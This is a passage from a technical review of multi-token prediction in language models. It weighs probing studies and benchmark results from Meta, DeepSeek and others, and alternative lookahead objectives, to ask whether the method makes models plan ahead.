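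The researchers suggest that this information helps the model plan ahead and so perform better, but the evidence for this is weak. In their main experiment, which used blocks of ten tokens, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 56.3% to 57.1%, a difference of about 11 problems out of 1,319. Halving the weight of the extra loss made the model worse at drafting later tokens, with 3.7 accepted per round instead of 4.0, but raised its accuracy to 59.1%. Doubling the weight lowered accuracy to 55.1%, below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

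Hidden states may come to hold more information about later tokens even without training on later targets. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned with additional next-token losses at shallow layers. Linear maps from the hidden states to the next three tokens indicated that this fine-tuning also put more information about upcoming tokens into the intermediate layers, although none of its losses involved a token beyond the next. A higher probe score after MTP might therefore come partly from additional supervision in general rather than from the later targets.

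In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied how much a model has to output at once. They trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. For a sum like 347 + 231, some models wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units (8, then 7, then 5), and others wrote it as a single token (578).

In the digit-by-digit models, linear probes trained on the hidden state at the equals sign could recover the units digit but stayed near chance for the tens and hundreds. In the whole-number models, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. It made little difference whether the models received the numbers in the question as single tokens or as separate digits.

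These models produced several digits in a single forward pass, which resembles MTP, but they were all trained with the ordinary next-token loss, and 578 was a single token in their vocabulary. The digits were therefore part of the token being predicted, not of later tokens. It is unsurprising that they were decodable, because the output head can't choose 578 over 568 unless the hidden state distinguishes them.

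The digit-by-digit models are more informative about NTP. They computed almost nothing about later digits when the current digit didn't depend on those digits. Baeumel and colleagues then reversed the order, so the models had to write the hundreds digit first. In 347 + 285 = 632, the first digit is 6 and not 5 because the tens digits add up to more than ten and carry 1 into the hundreds. A model therefore has to compute something about the later digits before writing the first.

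| Form of the numbers in the question | Second digit, units first | Second digit, hundreds first | Third digit, units first | Third digit, hundreds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The table gives the probes' accuracy at the last layer. Guessing would score 0.10. The later digits became easier to decode once they mattered for the first one. This fits Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs account, in which information about later tokens arises because it helps with the current prediction.

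The units-first version would also be a clean test of MTP. Meta's second head would have to predict the tens digit at the equals sign, where the NTP models barely represented it. Baeumel and colleagues didn't train an MTP model on this version.

### The missing interventions

These studies show that later tokens can become easier to decode after MTP, but they don't test whether the model uses this information to choose earlier words. None of them changes the hidden states of matched NTP and MTP models to compare how their outputs change, and none has an MTP model complete a couplet or choose between *a* and *an*.

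*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained with multi-token prediction (MTP). A rhyme experiment on one of them could show whether it plans, but testing whether MTP is the reason would require a matched model trained with next-token prediction.

Smaller pairs, like those Czinczoll and colleagues trained, are easier to produce. The article task would suit them, because Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models wrote *a* every time. Researchers could take the hidden state at *is* in a sentence about an accountant, shift it towards *nurse*, and measure how much the probability of *an* falls in each model. They would have to scale the shift to the normal variation in each model's hidden states, because MTP also changes how similar those states are to each other.

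A larger drop in probability in the MTP model would be evidence that MTP strengthens backward planning. If probes could read *accountant* more clearly from the MTP model but the effect on the article were no larger, the model would not be using the additional information to choose the article.

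## Do the gains in large models come from better planning?

The best-known evidence for multi-token prediction (MTP) comes from large training runs at Meta and DeepSeek, where models trained with MTP wrote more correct programs than comparable models trained with next-token prediction (NTP). Programming is a sensible test of planning because the first lines of a program have to suit the lines that follow. But explanations that don't involve planning fit the results at least as well. MTP also doesn't improve every score, and it makes most small models worse.

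### Meta's code models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They tested them on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems in which a model reads a description and writes a program that must pass a set of checks. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solves on average with one attempt at each.

| Parameters | MBPP, NTP | MBPP, 4 tokens | HumanEval, NTP | HumanEval, 4 tokens |
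|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

MTP made the two smallest models worse on both MBPP and HumanEval. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained with MTP solved 17% more MBPP problems and 12% more HumanEval problems, the figures given in the paper's summary. These are gains of 4.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

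Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that MTP becomes more useful as models grow, and suggest that this is why earlier researchers overlooked it. But if all six models were trained on about the same amount of code, the smallest had roughly 300 training tokens per parameter and the largest only seven. The results could also mean that MTP helps most when a model has little training data for its size.

Another experiment varied the number of predicted tokens in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of code. Its evaluation also included the introductory problems from APPS, a harder test.

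| Tokens predicted per position | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens gave the best results on MBPP and HumanEval but the worst on APPS. Predicting eight tokens lost most of the gain on MBPP, whereas we might expect longer predictions to help more if MTP worked by making models plan further ahead. This is only weak evidence against the planning explanation, because each extra head also takes a layer away from the trunk.

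With four-token prediction, plain linear heads scored 33.6 on MBPP, almost the same as full transformer layers. The design that most resembles planning backwards from a goal, because it starts with the most distant token, scored only 30.8.

The largest gain came from models that process code one byte at a time. Predicting eight bytes raised the MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3, while predicting 16 gave 28.6 and predicting 32 gave 23.0. Eight bytes are about three ordinary tokens of this code, so the byte model learned to predict about as far ahead as a three-token model does. Its score was close to the 30.0 of the token model trained with NTP, although it was trained on less code. Much of this gain may therefore come from compensating for the very small unit of text.

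### Summaries, exam questions and maths

The gains were less consistent on ordinary language. Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of text and averaged their scores on six standard benchmarks. The two-token model did as well as the NTP model, and the four-token model did slightly worse. The researchers argue that multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model generates text, since the model only rates answers written by someone else.

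They therefore also tested how well the models summarize, after further training on eight sets of articles. ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human summary, rose from 26.2 to 26.7 with two- or four-token prediction. After 500 billion tokens of pretraining, the gain was only about 0.3.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens but behind it after 500 billion, and the four-token model was behind at both points. As with repeated names, Gloeckle and colleagues think MTP helps a model learn the necessary circuits from limited data but hinders it afterwards. This reversal would be surprising if MTP had given the models a lasting ability to plan, although written reasoning may leave less need for internal planning.

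### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek tested its design on small and large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The small models had 15.7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, while the large ones had 228.7 billion parameters and were trained on 540 billion tokens. At each size, DeepSeek trained one model with NTP and another with an MTP module, which it removed before testing.

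The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on models of the larger size, in which DeepSeek changed how the network spreads tokens across its experts. This change is unrelated to predicting later tokens.

| Benchmark | Small, NTP | Small, MTP | Large, NTP | Large, MTP | Large, effect of changing the load balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 | −0.004 |
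| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 | +6.1 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 | +3.8 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 | +2.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 39.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | +1.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 39.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 56.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 | +1.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 | +1.0 |
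| MMLU (multiple choice) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 | −1.1 |

Most scores rose with MTP, and the HumanEval score rose the most. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the small model solved just 10 more and the large one 15 more. The change in load balancing also added 10 solved problems. Scores on MBPP, which tests a similar skill, rose by one point or less with MTP.

The MTP models predicted ordinary text from The Pile no better than the NTP models, so MTP didn't make the models better at next-token prediction in general. This result doesn't rule out planning, because the test supplies the true earlier tokens instead of ones the model chose.

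DeepSeek said only that MTP may enable better "pre-planning", and none of these benchmarks measures it. TriviaQA answers, for example, are only a few words long, and the score depends mostly on whether the model knows the fact.

### Smaller models usually get worse

Other developers tried MTP on smaller models and mostly found no benefit. *KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean–English model, compared NTP with DeepSeek's design in models with 1.33 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. The average of nine scores fell from 43.4 with NTP to 41.4 with MTP. The score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 65.2 to 49.1. The developers chose NTP for their final model, which has 10.8 billion parameters.

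Four of the nine scores rose, and the developers attribute the gains to a stronger signal for multi-step reasoning or factual recall. Some of these gains look doubtful. OpenBookQA rose from 23.0 to 27.6, but its questions have four options, so both models scored close to chance. The other large gains were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A weaker model may score higher on it because it has learned fewer of them.

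*Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) tested whether small models need a more gradual introduction to MTP. The forward curriculum starts with NTP and adds one predicted token at a time, while the reverse curriculum starts with MTP and removes one at a time. The models were trained on a mixed collection of texts with about 1.7 billion tokens, and the MTP models had four linear heads. The table shows how well the ordinary next-token head predicted new text, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

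| Training | 1.3 billion, tokens | 3 billion, tokens | 1.3 billion, bytes | 3 billion, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| MTP throughout | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Forward curriculum | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Reverse curriculum | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

MTP made prediction worse in token-level models, and the reverse curriculum reversed only part of the decline. The reverse curriculum did slightly better than NTP in byte-level models. Aynetdinov and Akbik suggest that a small model can hold only a limited amount of information about upcoming text, and that a few bytes contain less of it than a few words.

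Aynetdinov and Akbik's 3-billion-parameter model got worse with MTP, whereas Meta's model of the same size solved more MBPP problems, so size alone doesn't determine whether MTP helps. Meta's model was trained on code instead of mixed text, and on about 50 times as much data. A shortage of data relative to model size doesn't explain Meta's gain either, because Aynetdinov and Akbik's models had far less data per parameter than any of Meta's.

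Elsner, McNally and colleagues (2026), in *V-REX*, trained models to write short reports on veterinary X-rays. They expected MTP to work well because the reports follow a regular structure and the extra targets would get more out of limited data. In models of roughly 500 to 900 million parameters, it was "always slightly worse or at best, roughly even". They take the near-tie as a sign that MTP could help a model ten times larger, but they didn't train one.

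The most positive small-scale result comes from *Babies Learn to Look Ahead*, in which Aynetdinov and Akbik trained models with 130 million parameters on ten passes through 10 million words. Two-token prediction raised the score from 13.7 to 17.9 on entity tracking, where a model must track objects as a text describes changes to them. The reverse curriculum raised it to 18.6, but the forward curriculum didn't help. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, fell slightly with all three versions, and the average on a set of classification tasks hardly changed.

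According to the paper, MTP forces small models to look ahead, but entity tracking mainly requires remembering earlier text. The paper's training curves suggest a simpler explanation. The NTP model's entity-tracking score dropped sharply after the first pass through the data, probably because the model began to memorise the repeated text, and MTP slowed this decline.

It is also unclear whether the trend reverses with size in general. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* found that the noisy part of the MTP gradient interfered more with learning as models grew from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Over the same range, Meta's models went from doing worse with MTP to doing slightly better. These trends point in opposite directions, but the first is about predicting web text and the second is about solving programming problems.

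### Other explanations for the gains

Extra computation explains little of Meta's result. The models had equal numbers of parameters, and four-token training took about 7% longer at this size. When Gloeckle and colleagues trained the NTP model on five times as many tokens, its MBPP score rose from 30.0 to 40.7, or roughly 4.6 points for each doubling of the tokens. At that rate, 7% more training would add about half a point, while MTP added 3.8. DeepSeek did add parameters and computation, but only a single block, which is small relative to the whole network.

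DeepSeek's first reason for using MTP is that it gives **a denser training signal**. With several targets at each position, a model may learn more from the same text. This is consistent with Meta's results, where the gains shrank as the models trained on more text. On MBPP the advantage fell from 3.8 points after 200 billion tokens to 2.4 after a trillion, and on HumanEval it disappeared. But small models trained on little data should then benefit too, and most didn't. More targets seem to help only if the model has enough capacity to learn from them.

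Researchers could separate this explanation from planning by training a third model with the same number of extra targets but no later tokens among them, for example by adding next-token losses at earlier layers. If that model improved as much as the MTP model, looking ahead would not be the reason for the gains. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek reported such a comparison.

Regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, probably accounts for much of the result with 10 million words. It explains Meta's gains poorly, because they were largest when training covered less than one full pass through the data and smaller when it covered four.

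**Earlier learning of useful circuits** fits more of the evidence, especially the results on timing. MTP helped the smallest models when it was used at the start of training but not in the second half. Gloeckle and colleagues also added MTP to Llama 2, which was already trained, by training the model further on 200 billion tokens of code. This brought no significant improvement, and the HumanEval score fell from 31.4 to 27.9 with the standard four-token design. They suspect that the sudden change of objective disrupted what the model had learned.

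In the other direction, they took a model pretrained with four-token prediction, removed the extra heads, and trained it with NTP on difficult competition problems. It did better than both the model trained with NTP throughout and one that kept the four-token loss. So MTP can give the trunk something useful that remains after the extra loss is removed. That could be a planning mechanism, or equally a better way of copying variable names or matching brackets.

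This account doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek's small model gained six points on GSM8K after 1.33 trillion tokens, by which point it should have had ample time to learn the circuits from NTP. DeepSeek's lighter version of MTP, which predicts one extra token, may simply harm the model less than Meta's.

**Noise between training runs** could explain a good part of DeepSeek's gains, since DeepSeek reports only one model for each condition. It is less likely to explain Meta's result on MBPP, where both two- and four-token prediction beat next-token prediction at each of the four largest model sizes. However, Meta's error bars reflect only the choice of test problems, not how much the scores would change if Meta trained the same model again.

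The best argument for planning is that MTP tends to help when a model writes its own answer but not when it rates given ones, since only a model that writes its own text can benefit from choosing early words that suit later ones. But this pattern is not specific to looking ahead. In DeepSeek's large model, MTP raised scores on all eight tests with written answers and lowered the score on MMLU. The change in load balancing raised scores on seven of the eight, left one unchanged, and also lowered the score on MMLU.

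A more direct test would give both models the same programming problems twice. They would first write the whole program, then complete one from a correct opening, such as the first two lines. If MTP mainly improves early choices, its advantage should shrink when those choices are already made. If the advantage stayed the same, MTP would more likely have improved code writing in general.

### Why developers use it in 2026

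MTP is now common in large open models, but its popularity adds little evidence about planning. DeepSeek (2026) kept the method unchanged in DeepSeek-V4 because it had been "validated in DeepSeek-V3". The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is seven times as many parameters and about 60 times as many tokens as the largest model in the earlier comparison.

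Researchers also disagree about why other developers adopted MTP. *AdaMTP* (2026) says companies use it in pretraining for data efficiency and long-horizon planning, and cites DeepSeek-V3 and Xiaomi's MiMo. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent also cite MiMo, along with Qwen, but say the purpose is faster text generation. *AdaMTP* turns what DeepSeek described as a possible effect of MTP into a reason for using it.

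*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* lists quality and speed as advantages and calls speed more important. Faster generation also speeds up reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of that training writing attempts at problems. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia added a separate training stage, called MTP Boosting, that brings the extra heads' predictions closer to the main model's, so the main model accepts more of the drafted tokens.

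Making a model faster can make it less accurate. Zhao and colleagues train the extra heads to imitate the main head, and normally prevent this imitation loss from changing the main head's predictions. When they let the loss change them, the main model became easier to predict and the acceptance rate rose from 90.1% to 94.3%, but average accuracy fell from 11.7% to 10.2%.

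## Do objectives that look further ahead work better?

If multi-token prediction (MTP) helps by making models look ahead, more distant targets should help more. In Meta's runs, however, predicting four tokens mostly worked better than predicting eight. Those runs don't isolate the effect of distance, because each extra head also added a target and replaced a layer of the trunk. Later methods vary the number, distance and kind of targets more independently. Most of them discard the extra parts after training, so the model generates text with the same computation as one trained with next-token prediction (NTP). Latent lookahead, the last method in this section, also adds computation during generation.

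### One extra head, different targets

In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue that MTP captures mostly short-range structure. The informative part of a text may lie far beyond the next few tokens, and a separate head for every later token would be impractical. They therefore used one extra head and changed what it had to predict. They tested this in models with 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same trillion tokens.

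The simplest target was the token after next, as in ordinary MTP. Another was a token picked at random from a window of 4, 12 or 32 later tokens. A third was the set of tokens that appear in the next 12 or 100 positions, in any order. For this target, the head estimated whether each vocabulary item would appear, and the loss gave more weight to distinctive words.

The last target is a summary learned by a second model that reads text from right to left. In *Ada is training as an accountant*, the reverse model reads *accountant* and predicts *an*. At *as*, the main model's extra head has to predict the hidden state that the reverse model computed after reading *accountant*. That state holds information from the later text that helps predict the next word, and it can leave out the rest.

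Of these targets, this one comes closest to backward planning, but the reverse model may encode only that the noun begins with a vowel sound, not which noun it is.

The table gives the results in percent. For maths and code, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The ARC tests are multiple-choice.

| Extra target | GSM8K (maths) | MATH | MBPP (code) | HumanEval+ (code) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
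|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (NTP) | 71.6 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 47.8 | 53.1 | 71.8 |
| Token after next, Meta's design | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 73.6 |
| Token after next, DeepSeek's design | 70.4 | 33.5 | 67.8 | 52.6 | 42.6 | 61.7 |
| Random token, window of 4 | 63.9 | 27.7 | 65.8 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 72.2 |
| Random token, window of 12 | 62.1 | 28.7 | 62.3 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 71.0 |
| Random token, window of 32 | 59.8 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 56.4 |
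| Set of tokens, window of 12 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Set of tokens, window of 100 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 66.2 |
| Learned summary | 70.5 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 76.6 |

Looking further ahead hurt when the target was a single token. With a window of 32, the model did worse than the one trained with NTP on all six tests. Some of this may be due to the random choice of target position rather than the distance. If the head's input doesn't indicate which position to predict, the head can only learn an average over all of them.

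The learned summary did better than Meta's design on five tests and equally well on the sixth. Mahajan and colleagues emphasise its gains in maths, but these are gains over a design that had lowered maths scores. Compared with NTP, the learned summary was about one point worse on GSM8K and one point better on MATH, both within the margin of error. Its clearest gains over NTP were on HumanEval+, where predicting the token after next helped just as much, and on ARC-Easy, where the model doesn't write its own answer. We would expect a different pattern if looking further ahead had mainly improved planning.

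The learned summary also takes about twice as much computation, because the reverse model is as large as the main one. Mahajan and colleagues leave this out of the comparison, arguing that developers can reuse the reverse model and that text is now scarcer than computation. The reported errors are zero for next-token loss, so they probably reflect only the evaluation, and each row seems to describe a single trained model.

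In models with 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's design scored highest on both code tests. The learned summary scored 43.6% on GSM8K, compared with 41.0% for NTP. The ARC scores at this size were all close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### When a summary of the future helps

Two small tasks show more clearly what the summaries add. In the first, path-finding on star graphs, Mahajan and colleagues used graphs with two paths and gave Meta's design up to four extra heads.

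| Training | 2 paths of 6 nodes | 2 paths of 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 45% | 45% |
| MTP, 1 extra head | 66% | 48% |
| MTP, 4 extra heads | 97% | 48% |
| Set of all later nodes | 100% | 100% |

At the start node, the target set includes every later node. These range from the goal, which the model only has to copy, to the node that is hardest to predict. A single target therefore includes the easy cases that Frydenlund found missing from ordinary training.

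In the second task, the text consists of several unrelated groups, each listing three "children" and then their "parent". The children are easier to predict if the model already represents the parent, so looking ahead within a group helps. But a target made of all later tokens also includes the other groups, which the model can't predict. With more than six groups, models learned no faster with this target than with NTP, whereas they learned faster with the learned summary at every size tested, up to ten groups. All the models eventually produced fully consistent groups, so the learned summary sped up learning but didn't add an ability that models trained with NTP lacked.

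Czinczoll and colleagues independently tested the learned summary in models with about 1.4 billion parameters, using a different loss and a simpler head. It averaged 40.3 on 22 general benchmarks, compared with 40.4 for NTP. On the Countdown puzzles, the task that depends most on foresight, its three training runs scored 39.2%, 17.7% and 47.7%. Their average of 34.9% was the lowest of the targets compared, even though the summary looks furthest ahead, while NTP averaged 46.4%. Accuracy became unstable late in two of the three runs.

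The summary model did better on code. After fine-tuning on MBPP, it solved 15.6% of the problems within five attempts, compared with 11.4% for NTP. A smaller share of its failed programs contained errors such as misspelt variable names or missing imports (10.5% against 13.8%), although this difference is small relative to the variation between runs. Avoiding such errors mostly requires staying consistent with earlier lines.

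### Registers and the useful distance

*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* varies the prediction distance without adding heads. During training, it inserts an extra input token, called a register, after each real token. Each register predicts the token $d$ places ahead, where $d$ is a random number between 1 and a chosen maximum. Unlike the random-token head, the register receives $d$, through its position number. The register passes through every layer of the network, so the prediction can use far more computation than a one-layer head provides.

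Real tokens can't attend to registers, so removing the registers after training doesn't change the model's output. But registers do attend to real tokens, so their prediction errors backpropagate into the real tokens' hidden states and train them to hold information about later text.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2B, either on the original training problems or on a larger set of generated ones.

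| Furthest target | Registers, original set | Meta's heads, original set | Registers, larger set | Meta's heads, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 38.87 | 38.87 | 66.09 | 66.09 |
| 2 | 41.93 | 40.66 | 67.15 | 66.69 |
| 3 | 41.60 | 40.59 | 68.01 | 66.36 |
| 4 | 42.10 | 39.78 | 68.33 | 65.53 |
| 6 | 39.90 | 40.23 | 68.16 | 65.55 |

Most of the gain on the original set came from looking one token further ahead than next-token prediction (NTP) does. Looking six tokens ahead instead of four removed much of that gain, but made little difference on the larger set. Training with registers takes more compute, but the other methods did not improve when given about twice as many passes through the data. In Llama 3 8B, registers raised accuracy on the original set from 66.4% to 67.9%, and in Gemma they also slightly improved summaries. The paper calls the effect planning, but all these tests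 measure only output quality.

Its experiments on images suggest why a fixed number of tokens is a poor measure of distance. The model writes a picture row by row as a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, so the token directly below another comes 16 positions later. The FID score, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), improved from 6.18 to 5.79 with targets up to four tokens ahead in the sequence, and to 5.09 with targets from a small square extending to the right and downwards.

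The square extended three rows down, so some of these targets came as many as 51 tokens later in the sequence, though they were still close in the picture. When the researchers enlarged the square from four tokens wide to five, the score got worse again, from 5.03 to 5.53 in a version with fewer registers. Distant targets can help when they depend strongly on the present token, but words 51 tokens apart rarely depend on each other as closely as neighbouring parts of a picture do.

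Countdown may be an example in text. In Czinczoll and colleagues' experiments, Meta's design did better with eight predicted tokens than with four. An equation such as 97 − 40 = 57 takes five tokens if each number and symbol is one token. Four predictions from the start of an equation stop before the result, while eight reach into the next equation. DeepSeek's design did no better with eight tokens (55.1%) than with four (55.4%), perhaps because its modules receive the true intermediate tokens.

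### Ranking tokens by nearness

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* proposes training models to predict the order of upcoming tokens, an easier target than the exact token at each position. In its initial experiment, a small transformer was trained with 16 prediction heads, and the loss was higher and fell more slowly for tokens further ahead. The paper concludes that predicting exact distant tokens is too difficult to be a useful extra task.

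In its alternative, token order prediction (TOP), a second output layer ranks the vocabulary by how soon each token will next appear. Let $d(v)$ be the number of places until token $v$ next appears, and $W$ the size of the window. The method gives the token a score of $W-d(v)$, excludes tokens that don't appear in the window, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. The constant $W$ cancels, which leaves

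$$q(v)=\frac{e^{-d(v)}}{\sum_u e^{-d(u)}}.$$

A cross-entropy loss trains the output layer to match these weights. After *Ada is*, the targets are 0.64 for *training*, 0.24 for *as*, 0.09 for *an* and 0.03 for *accountant*.

The paper uses windows as long as the whole input, but TOP is still a short-range method because its formula divides the weight by about 2.7 for each step further ahead. In a long text without repeated words, the next token gets 63% of the weight, and the first four tokens together get 98%. A window of 4,096 tokens therefore gives almost the same target as a window of 4, which may be why changing the window had no consistent effect in models with 340 million parameters. The paper suggests that different tasks need different amounts of lookahead, but chance differences between training runs would explain the results just as well.

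TOP still beat NTP on seven of nine general benchmarks in models with 7 billion parameters trained on 104 billion tokens, while Meta's design did worse than NTP on seven. TOP's largest gain was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score rose from 24.3 to 30.9. Results were mixed on tasks where foresight might matter more. After further training on maths or code, the TOP model scored higher than the NTP model on GSM8K (55.6% against 53.5%) and MBPP, but lower on MATH and HumanEval.

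On star graphs, TOP solved all four sizes tested, including five paths of five nodes, which neither Meta's nor DeepSeek's design solved. At the start node, TOP's target gives some weight to every node on the path, so it includes the same mixture of easy and hard lookups as the set of later nodes. A weight of only 0.03 on the goal seems to have been enough. Four-token MTP covers the same nodes, so the kind of target mattered more here than the number of tokens.

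### Predicting later hidden states

A model can also learn to predict its own later hidden states. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists several methods that train models to do this and describes their aim as getting more information from each training step, which doesn't require the model to plan.

In the simpler version of Czinczoll and colleagues' method, a small network reads the last-layer state at one position and predicts an intermediate-layer state $k$ positions later. Training treats the later state as fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by making its target easier to predict. Looking further ahead helped on Countdown, a task that needs foresight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% at $k=1$ to 55.5% at $k=4$ and 56.7% at $k=8$, so most of the gain came by $k=4$. The average on general benchmarks stayed within half a point of NTP even at $k=10$.

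*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) builds on Teoh and colleagues' method of predicting the next hidden state. Errors build up when this prediction is repeated to look further ahead, so Shi and colleagues combine the last few hidden states into one coarser vector and also predict the coarser vector several positions later in a single step.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, NTP scored 8.8%, MTP 9.2%, Teoh and colleagues' method 10.6% and the new method 11.3%. The new method's gain over NTP is about four of the test's 164 problems. The coarser target also reduced errors in predicting later tokens, up to eight steps ahead. However, a small added network makes these predictions with the true tokens as input, so the predictions don't show what the main model uses when it chooses a word.

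Few of these papers examine the main model's hidden states. Czinczoll and colleagues used probes and found that the learned summary gained extra information about later tokens but worsened next-token prediction about 100 times as much as their best version did. Mahajan and colleagues looked only at the reverse model's attention, which mostly stayed within one group of a parent and its children, and left probes and activation patching to future work. The papers on registers and token order report no such analysis.

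### Hidden steps before each choice

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, let a model compute for longer before it commits to a token. Suppose the first empty cell of a Sudoku row could be 1 or 3, but a later cell in that row can only be 3. The first cell must then be 1, and a model that works out the later cell first can avoid a guess. Their method, latent lookahead, works as follows:

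1. At a chosen point, such as the end of the puzzle, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were another input token.
2. It repeats this for a set number of hidden steps. Training teaches each step to predict one of the upcoming true tokens.
3. The hidden steps attend to each other in both directions, so the first can use information from later ones.
4. The model picks its next visible token from the first hidden step.

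Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch and compared latent lookahead with next-token prediction and with "pause" tokens, which add the same number of input positions but are not trained to predict the later tokens. In ProsQA, the task is to determine which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a given start.

| Task | NTP | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
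| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gain was largest on full Sudoku, where the model took 70 hidden steps, enough to cover the whole answer. On mazes, the difference from next-token prediction was only about six of 200 test problems.

Some of the improvement comes from the extra computation alone. A model that kept the hidden steps but trained only the last one to predict a token still did better than NTP, though worse than the full method. Hidden steps also worked better than extra layers. A 32-layer NTP model solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while the two-layer model with 15 hidden steps, which use about as much computation as 30 layers, solved 89%. Ordinary MTP, which has no hidden steps, stopped improving as the number of predicted tokens grew.

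Two further results suggest that information about later tokens shaped the first choice. Noci and colleagues converted the first hidden step into token probabilities and found, in a small Sudoku, that these moved towards the correct number as the model added more steps. Accuracy was also lower when they trained a version whose hidden steps couldn't attend to later ones. These results are more direct evidence of backward planning than a benchmark gain is, but they didn't alter the hidden steps of a trained model to see whether its first choice would change.

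The method did little for models already pretrained on ordinary text. Noci and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and its GSM8K score changed from 38.0% to 39.0% with four hidden steps and to 37.9% with six. A smaller Qwen model gained at most 0.7 points on GSM8K and nothing on Sudoku. They suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly. It may also be hard to teach a pretrained model to use its own hidden states as input.

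Latent lookahead needs many extra passes through the network. *Can the Future Inform the Present?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes a method that aims for a similar effect in a single pass. The method keeps the extra MTP predictions during generation and feeds them back into next-token prediction, so a forecast of *accountant* could directly influence the choice of *an*. The paper describes its early results as inconclusive but suggests that the method could work better in larger models.
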